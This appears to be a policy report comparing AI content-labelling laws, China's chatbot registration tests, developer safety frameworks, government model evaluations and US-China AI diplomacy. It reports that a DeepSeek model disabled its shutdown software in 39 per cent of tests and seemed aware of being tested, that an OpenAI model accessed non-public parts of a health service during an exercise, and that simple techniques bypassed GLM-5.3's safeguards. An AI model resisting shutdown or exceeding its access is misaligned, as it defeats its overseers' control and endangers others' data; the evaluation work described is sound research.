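California's law originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, and it required their providers to offer an optional visible label. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026, removed the user threshold and the requirement to offer a visible label. It also tied the hidden mark to widely recognised industry standards. California therefore moved closer to Europe on hidden marks and further from Europe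 and China on visible labels, two months after its law took effect.

California had postponed that start from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* reports that the timing was deliberate. In Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that wrote the European marking rules said California's law had been "instrumental" in helping them define and negotiate those rules. This is a press release from a senator who helped write the law, but the chairs had no obvious reason to give California credit for their work. California and the EU influenced each other's rules on labelling AI content.

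There is less evidence that Europe and China copied each other. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, already required disclosure of deepfakes. Yu dates China's first labelling requirement for platforms to the same year. Both governments were probably responding to the same fakes.

### One picture in several markets

Suppose a travel agency asks an image generator for a photograph of a seaside hotel that does not exist. The picture is 1,500 pixels wide and 1,000 high, and the agency posts it on social media in China, France, California and South Korea.

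When an agency makes a picture with an AI generator in China, the generator must print a label such as "AI generated" in a corner, in letters at least 50 pixels high, and add a hidden mark. The agency declares that the picture is AI-generated when posting it, and the platform reads the hidden mark and adds its own notice. If the agency used an American generator that does not add the Chinese mark, the platform would have to rely on the agency's declaration or on other traces of AI.

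If an agency in France publishes an AI-generated picture of a hotel, the generator adds the hidden marks and the agency adds the visible label, because viewers could mistake the hotel for a real one. A tourist who posted the same picture for fun would not need to label it, since the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use. In China, the tourist would have to declare that it was AI-generated.

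In California, only the provider of the AI generator currently has a duty to mark content, and viewers may see no label. From 1 January 2027, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will require social media platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for marks that follow widely adopted standards and let users inspect them. It will also prohibit the platforms from knowingly removing the marks.

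South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires labels on generated content (Völkerrechtsblog, *When AI Rules Diverge*, 2026). The AI company, not the agency, is responsible for them. A machine-readable mark can be enough for ordinary content, but a realistic fake like this one needs a notice that people can perceive.

| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Generator | Generator | Generator |
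| Visible label | Generator, then platform | Business or public body publishing a deepfake | None |
| Duty on private users | Declare AI content | None | None |
| Who looks for marks | Platforms | Anyone, with the generator's free detector (Code) | Anyone, with the generator's free tool; large platforms from January 2027 |
| Text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Penalty | Set by other laws | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

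### Could one mark satisfy everyone?

The best candidate is C2PA, a specification for recording where a file came from. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the coalition behind it in 2021. The generator's software writes a record of how it made the picture, adds a hash, and signs the record with a secret key. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and altering the file changes the code. Anyone can use the signature and hash to check who made the record and whether the file has changed since.

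A C2PA record can hold all the information California law requires. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the European code's criteria for signed metadata, although the code does not name it. But a screenshot does not preserve the record, and many websites delete metadata from uploaded pictures. The code therefore calls for a watermark as well, and C2PA alone might not meet California's requirement that a label be "extraordinarily difficult" to remove.

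C2PA does not satisfy the Chinese standard, which prescribes its own field and seven named entries. Digital Policy Alert describes a Chinese technical guide that stores these entries in XMP, a metadata format used worldwide, under a label belonging to the standards committee TC260. An image file can hold both the Chinese entries and a C2PA record. A generator could therefore meet the marking rules in all these markets with one file that contains a watermark, a C2PA record, the Chinese entries and a visible label.

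When a Chinese platform confirms that a picture is AI-generated, it must add its own name and a new number to the metadata. This changes the file, so the C2PA signature would normally no longer match it unless the platform signed a new record. A picture sent from Shanghai to Los Angeles could arrive with an invalid signature because the platform had followed Chinese law.

Software could fix this with little effort, so it is a much smaller obstacle than rewriting CUDA code for a Huawei chip. Detection is harder to unify because each company's watermark needs its own detector. The European code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors, either through a common standard for querying them or through a public signal in the file that identifies the right detector.

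### Do companies comply?

Yu reported that four months after China's rules took effect, the main generators had labelled more than 150 billion items and platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. We can't calculate a compliance rate from these figures, because nobody knows how much AI content went unlabelled. The 150 billion items include text as well as images, audio and video, so most of them could be chatbot answers.

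TC260's own secretariat surveyed Chinese internet users one month after the labelling system started. Of those surveyed, 76.4 per cent said they had noticed more labels, and 60 per cent found them useful. Yu described the system as at the stage of "basic implementation" and promised more inspections.

Independent evidence from elsewhere mostly predates the legal duties. In 2025 Bram Rijsbosch and two colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their pictures adequately. That October, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and only in its description. Repeating both tests in 2027 would show how much Article 50 and the Californian law had changed labelling.

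For now, the best European evidence is the list of organisations that have promised to follow the code. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section on marking. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Midjourney and xAI are missing, as are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, although Lenovo signed. All of these companies must obey Article 50 if they offer image generators in Europe, whether or not they signed.

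None of these rules works well against someone who runs an open-weight image model at home and deletes the code that adds the mark. From January 2027, California will bar websites that host models for download from knowingly offering systems that fail to add the required marks. But a user can still alter a compliant model after downloading it.

### How a chatbot gets permission in China

China's labelling measures also connect to its rules on launching services, because companies must submit material about their labels when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. The usual route for a new public chatbot has five steps.

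1. The company decides whether its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials apply this description to almost any public chatbot.
2. It files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, explaining what the algorithm does and assessing its risks. The 2022 rules allow ten working days after launch for this, so the filing alone is not permission.
3. It assesses the service's training data, answers and safeguards, and writes a report.
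4. The regulator's provincial office reviews the report and tests the service.
5. The national office reviews the application again. If it approves, it adds the service to a public list, and the company must display its registration number.

China's review has in practice become a licensing process, although the 2023 Measures mention only a security assessment and an algorithm filing, and the Chinese word for the process, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou company whose model failed its first test. Officials ran the test at the company's office, the reason for the failure was unclear, and the company took months to pass.

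By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services. The total passed 600 by November 2025, and local offices had recorded about 300 more products that used an already registered model. Such products can follow a shorter procedure. These figures include many specialised services as well as general chatbots. The regulator does not publish how many applicants failed or gave up, so the totals are weak evidence of how strict it is. The University of Turku reports that local regulators have also acted against services that never filed.

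### The test questions

In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document setting out what the assessment should cover. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but officials judge applications by it, so it has more influence on which chatbots reach the public than many mandatory standards do.

The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The company prepares three sets of questions.

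| Question set | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

The third set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid the whole subject. The model has to answer some political questions and refuse others. The developer must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96 per cent of them acceptable.

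The pass mark for the first set is less demanding than it looks. Each political risk must be covered by at least 50 of the 2,000 questions, or 2.5 per cent, so a model could fail every question about one such risk and still score about 97 per cent. The regulator's own tests would probably catch a chatbot that failed every question on separatism, but the published threshold does not guarantee that it would be caught. The 31 risks do not include loss of control over the model, although the document advises developers to pay attention to that danger.

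### What Europe and the United States check before launch

The EU will also require providers of high-risk AI systems to complete a conformity assessment before the systems go on sale, under Article 43 of the AI Act, once the postponed duties begin in December 2027. For most listed uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documents against the law, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, as well as many products that already needed outside assessment under other EU laws, such as medical devices.

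Europe and China require checks on different AI systems. A general chatbot needs registration in China but no conformity assessment in the EU, unless someone adapts it for a high-risk use. Internal company software that ranks job applicants will need an assessment in the EU, but it generally needs no generative AI registration in China because the public does not use it. Both governments could report that they check risky AI before launch, but a company selling both products would find almost no overlap in the compliance work.

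The United States has no general equivalent. Its medical regulator reviews many AI devices before sale, but federal reviews of frontier models are voluntary. Jernite and colleagues describe a federal approach that relies on companies' commitments before harm occurs and lawsuits afterward. The Senate proposal to let the government block unsafe models would bring the country closer to requiring permission.

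### Why labels spread and registration did not

Labels help with problems that most governments recognise, such as fraud, impersonation and fabricated news footage. A label leaves the content online, so governments can agree to require one without agreeing on what people may say. Some of the test questions in China's registration process would be acceptable elsewhere too, including those on discrimination and terrorism. But registration also lets officials keep a chatbot off the market because of its political answers. An American law that did the same would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, and European courts would probably reject one too.

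Pre-launch control has advantages for a company that passes. Völkerrechtsblog's article argues that the Chinese model may reduce the risk of lawsuits, but that officials can enforce its rules selectively. A government could adopt pre-launch approval without its political requirements by making developers pass tests for dangerous capabilities. The EU already requires these tests for the most capable models, but it doesn't require approval before launch.

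Labelling rules also reflect different views of privacy. A Chinese hidden mark identifies the company and the individual item, and Chinese services must verify their users' identities, so the authorities can potentially trace a picture to the person who requested it. The Chinese measures direct companies to share label information to fight crime. California generally forbids its checking tools from revealing personal information found in a file unless the person consents. The European code encourages providers to keep such information separate from the AI mark. If China and C2PA's members agreed on a common format, they would still have to decide who could find out which user made a picture.

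## What developers and testing institutes do in practice

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, held back the weights (trained parameters) of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because it was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected partners got early access, and Z.ai planned to offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that Z.ai's language echoed Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model that spring. They also quoted an observer who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. China's rules on AI services, which mostly cover content, did not require the delay.

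### What the frameworks cover

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and other American developers followed. In most frameworks, the developer names a danger, defines how capable a model must be to make that danger serious, tests new models, and adds safeguards when a model reaches that level.

| Developer | Main dangers | Levels | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; sabotage by the model | Mostly described in words | Stronger safeguards |
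| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | "High" and "critical" | Safeguards before release, or during development at the higher level; leaders can overrule the internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | "Critical capability levels" | A review of safeguards; unclear who can stop a release |
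| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | Mostly described in words | Stronger safeguards or limits on release |
| xAI | Weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Partly test scores | No procedure linking a breach to a release decision |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI | Cyberattacks; biological threats; manipulation; loss of control | Yellow and red lines | More oversight at yellow; possible limits on development or release at red |

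The developers' lists of dangers all include help with biological weapons. Google's and Shanghai's also include manipulation, but OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger in April 2025.

A nonprofit laboratory and a social enterprise published the Chinese framework in the table in July 2025 as an example for other developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the framework's red lines for biology, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework recommends checking for this with two benchmarks, one of which, WMDP-Bio, is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A high score shows that a model knows dangerous facts, but not how much more a person could do with its help. Trials that compare people working with and without the model would measure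 that better, but they are slow and expensive.

In a July 2025 evaluation report, the Shanghai laboratory found that none of the recent models it tested had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none had crossed the one for cyberattacks. The cyberattack result is badly out of date, since GLM-5.3 came out a year later.

Zhang and colleagues see "emerging global convergence" around frameworks of this kind and recommend that Chinese regulators make them compulsory. Their evidence for convergence is good for the EU and the American states, but for China it consists mainly of official guidance that lists the same dangers and of one framework that no leading commercial developer has to follow.

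### What Chinese companies have promised

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The companies agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and to stop developing or releasing any model whose risks they could not keep below those levels. Zhipu was the only company from mainland China in the original group. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that China's government did not join the governments' statement at the same summit.

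Zhipu had still not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) came out, about seventeen months after the deadline. The French company Mistral, which had made the same promise, had not published a full one either.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed domestic commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including with adversarial tests. A revised version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Neither version includes an equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop.

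Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not disclose the results. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, reported in November 2025 that it had tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It rated two as high risk, partly because of how often people without expertise could use them to produce complete attack code. Chinese institutions therefore test for some of the same dangers as American ones, but outsiders can see much less of their testing.

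### Grading both groups by one method

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The overall scores use the American scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

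| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
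| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The five American companies (counting Google DeepMind) have an average grade of 1.78, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is almost twice the gap between those averages, so a company's country is a poor guide to its grade. Z.ai and Alibaba also scored higher than Meta and xAI on current harms, a category that includes safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarks.

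The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) allows a comparison between two editions. With letter grades converted to points, the gap between the American and Chinese averages on safety frameworks narrowed from about 1.7 to 1.5, because Alibaba rose from an F to a D-. The gap in overall grades widened from about 0.8 to 1.1. Neither change is large enough to count as a trend. The institute added indicators on military use and major incidents between the editions, and with only three Chinese companies, a change in one company's grade noticeably moves the average.

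Scores on the index also depend on disclosure. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so any careful work they kept private would add little to their scores. One of the six areas, existential safety, reflects the institute's own priorities, and the institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover it.

### Publishing a framework and following it

Developers have followed their frameworks in some public cases. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required. OpenAI did something similar two months later with an agent it treated as having "high" biological capability. In both cases the framework required extra work but did not prevent the release.

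A promise to stop puts a company at a much greater disadvantage, especially if its rivals carry on. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally as they approached a dangerous threshold. Some of the revised promises depend on what competitors do. American developers have therefore converged here too, but towards weaker commitments.

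Z.ai, by contrast, delayed GLM-5.3 without having published any rule that required it. The delay probably achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, but they are right that checking users' identities cannot restrict people who have downloaded the weights.

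### What government testers found

The American testing centre CAISI, now called CAISSI, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them. The DeepSeek models were far easier to hijack or trick into misbehaving, and they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. CAISI next evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and reported that it was "highly censored" in Chinese.

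CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more detailed. The centre downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and measured its abilities on nine benchmarks. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model about six months older, and in hacking it matched an Anthropic model about four months older. One benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, compared with 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

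How well GLM-5.2's safeguards worked depended on how CAISI tested them. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when testers added a known trick for getting past refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it tools and ten tasks that involved building an attack. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it.

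CAISI noted that Z.ai had released no results of its own on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards. American developers usually publish some of these results with a new model. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below that of the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that no developer could have trained on.

Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were public. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench but never gained full control of a target, which the best models did in about 20 of the 41 tasks. The testers also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on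 average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

The model completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. If each attempt had the same chance of success, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the result is weak evidence of how reliable the model is. The simulated network also had no defenders and was designed to have a way in.

### Testing a rival's products

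CAISI has an interest in the outcome. NIST says the centre's tasks include assessing "adversary" AI systems, looking for malign foreign influence and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. The recent model assessments in NIST's list of the centre's publications all cover Chinese models, using American ones for comparison. Politicians use such comparisons to support industrial policy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that ordinary evaluations may miss risks in Chinese models, and headed its first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative".

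The comparison also depends on how CAISI tested each model's safeguards. It tested American models as the public gets them, including filters that the developer runs alongside the model. It tested GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights, without any filters that Z.ai might run on its own service, and warned that Z.ai's service could give different results. This is a reasonable way to measure what an attacker can do, because an attacker can download the weights too, but the results are a poor guide to how much effort each company puts into protecting its ordinary customers.

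Several things reduce the risk of bias. CAISI publishes its methods, and anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the public tests. It also reported results that favoured Z.ai. Other testers have since reached similar conclusions about the successor, GLM-5.3. CAISI and the American security firm Irregular both called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

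A Chinese group has also published critical results. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University. When the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. That fell to 2 per cent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek, and warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Researchers in Britain and the United States run similar tests and have the same problem, so methods are spreading between the two ecosystems even though their governments do not test together.

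### Joint tests and comparable results

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 under another name as a group of government testing bodies. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China.

For the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean experts examined Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages, mainly to find out how differences in method affect results. Singapore led the second test, which involved nine members but not the United States. They put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, from French to Telugu. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI program that graded the answers,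 judged against human reviewers, varied in the same way. A model that passes a safety test in English may therefore fail the same test in Kiswahili, or may only appear to fail because the program graded its answers wrongly.

The same nine members ran a third exercise in 2025 on AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. They focused on testing methods because agents are harder to test than chatbots. Testers must decide how many attempts an agent gets, what tools it can use and how much text it may generate, and each choice can change the score.

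Published scores for the same Chinese model can vary between reports and with the prompt used. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in early July 2026. Two weeks later, the joint report with Britain gave it 24 per cent. If a law had barred the release of any model that scored above 23 per cent, GLM-5.2 would have passed in the first report and failed in the second. On mathematics tests, a prompt supplied by Z.ai that did little more than specify the answer format raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10 per cent.

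Estimates of how far Chinese or open models lag behind the leaders vary for similar reasons. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a smaller figure for GLM-5.3 but covers only hacking ability.

Testers agree fairly well on which models are more capable, even when they use different tests, but less on exact scores, which is a problem for any rule that depends on a threshold. The network has published a list of key practices for evaluations, along with the questions it has not settled. For now, one government could reasonably use another's report to decide which models to examine first, but it would need to know the exact test set-up before relying on the scores.

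### Who signed the EU's Code

The European Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, in August 2025, had about two dozen companies. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese companies. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty.

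If the Code had a Brussels effect, signatories would also apply its measures to customers outside the EU. The large American signatories each have a single framework for all markets, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published a framework before the Code existed. The Future of Life Institute found that these three, along with Meta and xAI, updated their frameworks as both European and American deadlines approached. Those deadlines fell months apart, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which mattered more.

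Manipulation is a better test of the EU's influence, because the Code requires signatories to assess it and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. Google added harmful manipulation to its worldwide framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out. The timing is consistent with a Brussels effect, though Google's researchers had already studied manipulation for years. A company could also assess manipulation only in its confidential report to the Commission and change nothing elsewhere, and outsiders cannot tell how many signatories have done this.

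Among these companies, at least, publishing a framework is more closely associated with being covered by California's law, or with having started voluntarily before it, than with signing the EU's Code. Mistral signed the Code but has not published a full framework, while Meta refused to sign and has published one. California's law requires full publication and the Code does not, but Schwab and colleagues put Mistral's models below the law's computing threshold.

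## Agreements between governments

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The official Chinese account does not mention military decisions. An agreement that only one side has described is weak evidence that two countries' norms are converging. A text that both governments have published is better evidence, and a ratified treaty is better still if it changes what governments have to do.

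### Declarations, a code and a treaty

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England in November 2023. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to work together on identifying the risks. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no deadlines or reporting requirements.

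Support for later summit statements depended heavily on the politics at the time. China did not join the governments' statement at Seoul in May 2024. It signed the Paris statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to. A year later, the United States and China both endorsed a voluntary declaration at New Delhi. A researcher who looked only at signatures would conclude that the two countries had agreed, disagreed and agreed again, but none of these texts required either country to change a law.

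The G7, which does not include China, started the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October it published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's eleven actions include testing models, reporting incidents and helping users identify AI content. Since 2025 the OECD has collected companies' accounts of how they follow the code, and about twenty organisations took part in the first round. They answered the same questions, so readers can compare their accounts, but the OECD does not check them.

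The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, binds any state that ratifies it. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the ten parties that signed on the first day. Canada and Japan signed later. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, that people harmed by it can seek a remedy, and that its risks are assessed. Each state can apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or deal with the risks from their use of AI in some other way. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it has no court or fines.

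Signing the convention does not by itself make these duties binding. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and ratification would need the Senate's approval. The EU plans to carry out the treaty mainly through its AI Act, so European companies would take on few new duties. China took no part in the negotiations, so the convention is better evidence about Europe and its partners than about the two largest AI powers.

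### The Washington summit

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An earlier attempt under President Biden had produced one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, credited the Beijing summit with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. The American specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the new channels would achieve much.

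Officials did discuss AI that September, during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). When the visit ended, each government published its own list of results, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
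| Its subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that officials from the two governments must have negotiated them. The match is the best evidence from 2026 that the governments agreed on anything about AI.

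The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's list does not use that term. In the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later, Trump talks about super intelligence and Xi about artificial intelligence. The difference probably does not affect the scope of the talks, because Trump simply replaced one term with the other in an executive order on 29 September (the White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026). But it is a reason to be cautious about other agreements that only one government has announced.

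### What the incident channel lacks

Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

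In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, investigators in Beijing would have found an intrusion from an American company's computers and might have suspected an intelligence agency. A prompt call from Washington could have helped if the investigators had believed it.

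But the US government can only warn China about incidents it knows about. The US state laws on frontier models might not require a developer to report an intrusion that hurt nobody. The channel's usefulness therefore depends partly on each country's domestic reporting rules, which the two governments have not tried to align.

A crisis line also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments later agreed in Washington to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could help if an AI incident looked like a military one.

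### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the American side expected the dialogue to include exchanges of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had mentioned neither subject.

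After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The guardrails therefore have no known content that developers could comply with or researchers could compare with any law.

The Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI *anquan* (safety or security) risks, and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. These are each leader's own statements, and the only joint decision in the account is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

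Bessent gave at least two versions of the agreement on military decisions in a single interview. In one, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. In the other, no "major military operation" would start without a human involved. If an officer launched a hundred drones that then chose their own targets, the first version would require a person to take part in choosing the targets, while the officer's order to launch might be enough to satisfy the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

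In an earlier agreement, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima agreement covers much less than Bessent's but is better evidence of a shared norm, because both governments included it in their published accounts.

It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November. Two days before the summit, the two governments had announced no separate date for it. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested in September that the "next exchange" meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, it took place, since both leaders raised AI there. But a few minutes in a conversation that also covered Taiwan, trade and drugs is different from a meeting of specialists on how to test models. The Chinese account mentions no such meeting.

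### Talks and chip restrictions together

The new American restrictions on rented computing power took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement on 16 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive small circles" (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The summit still went ahead, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and upbeat talks.

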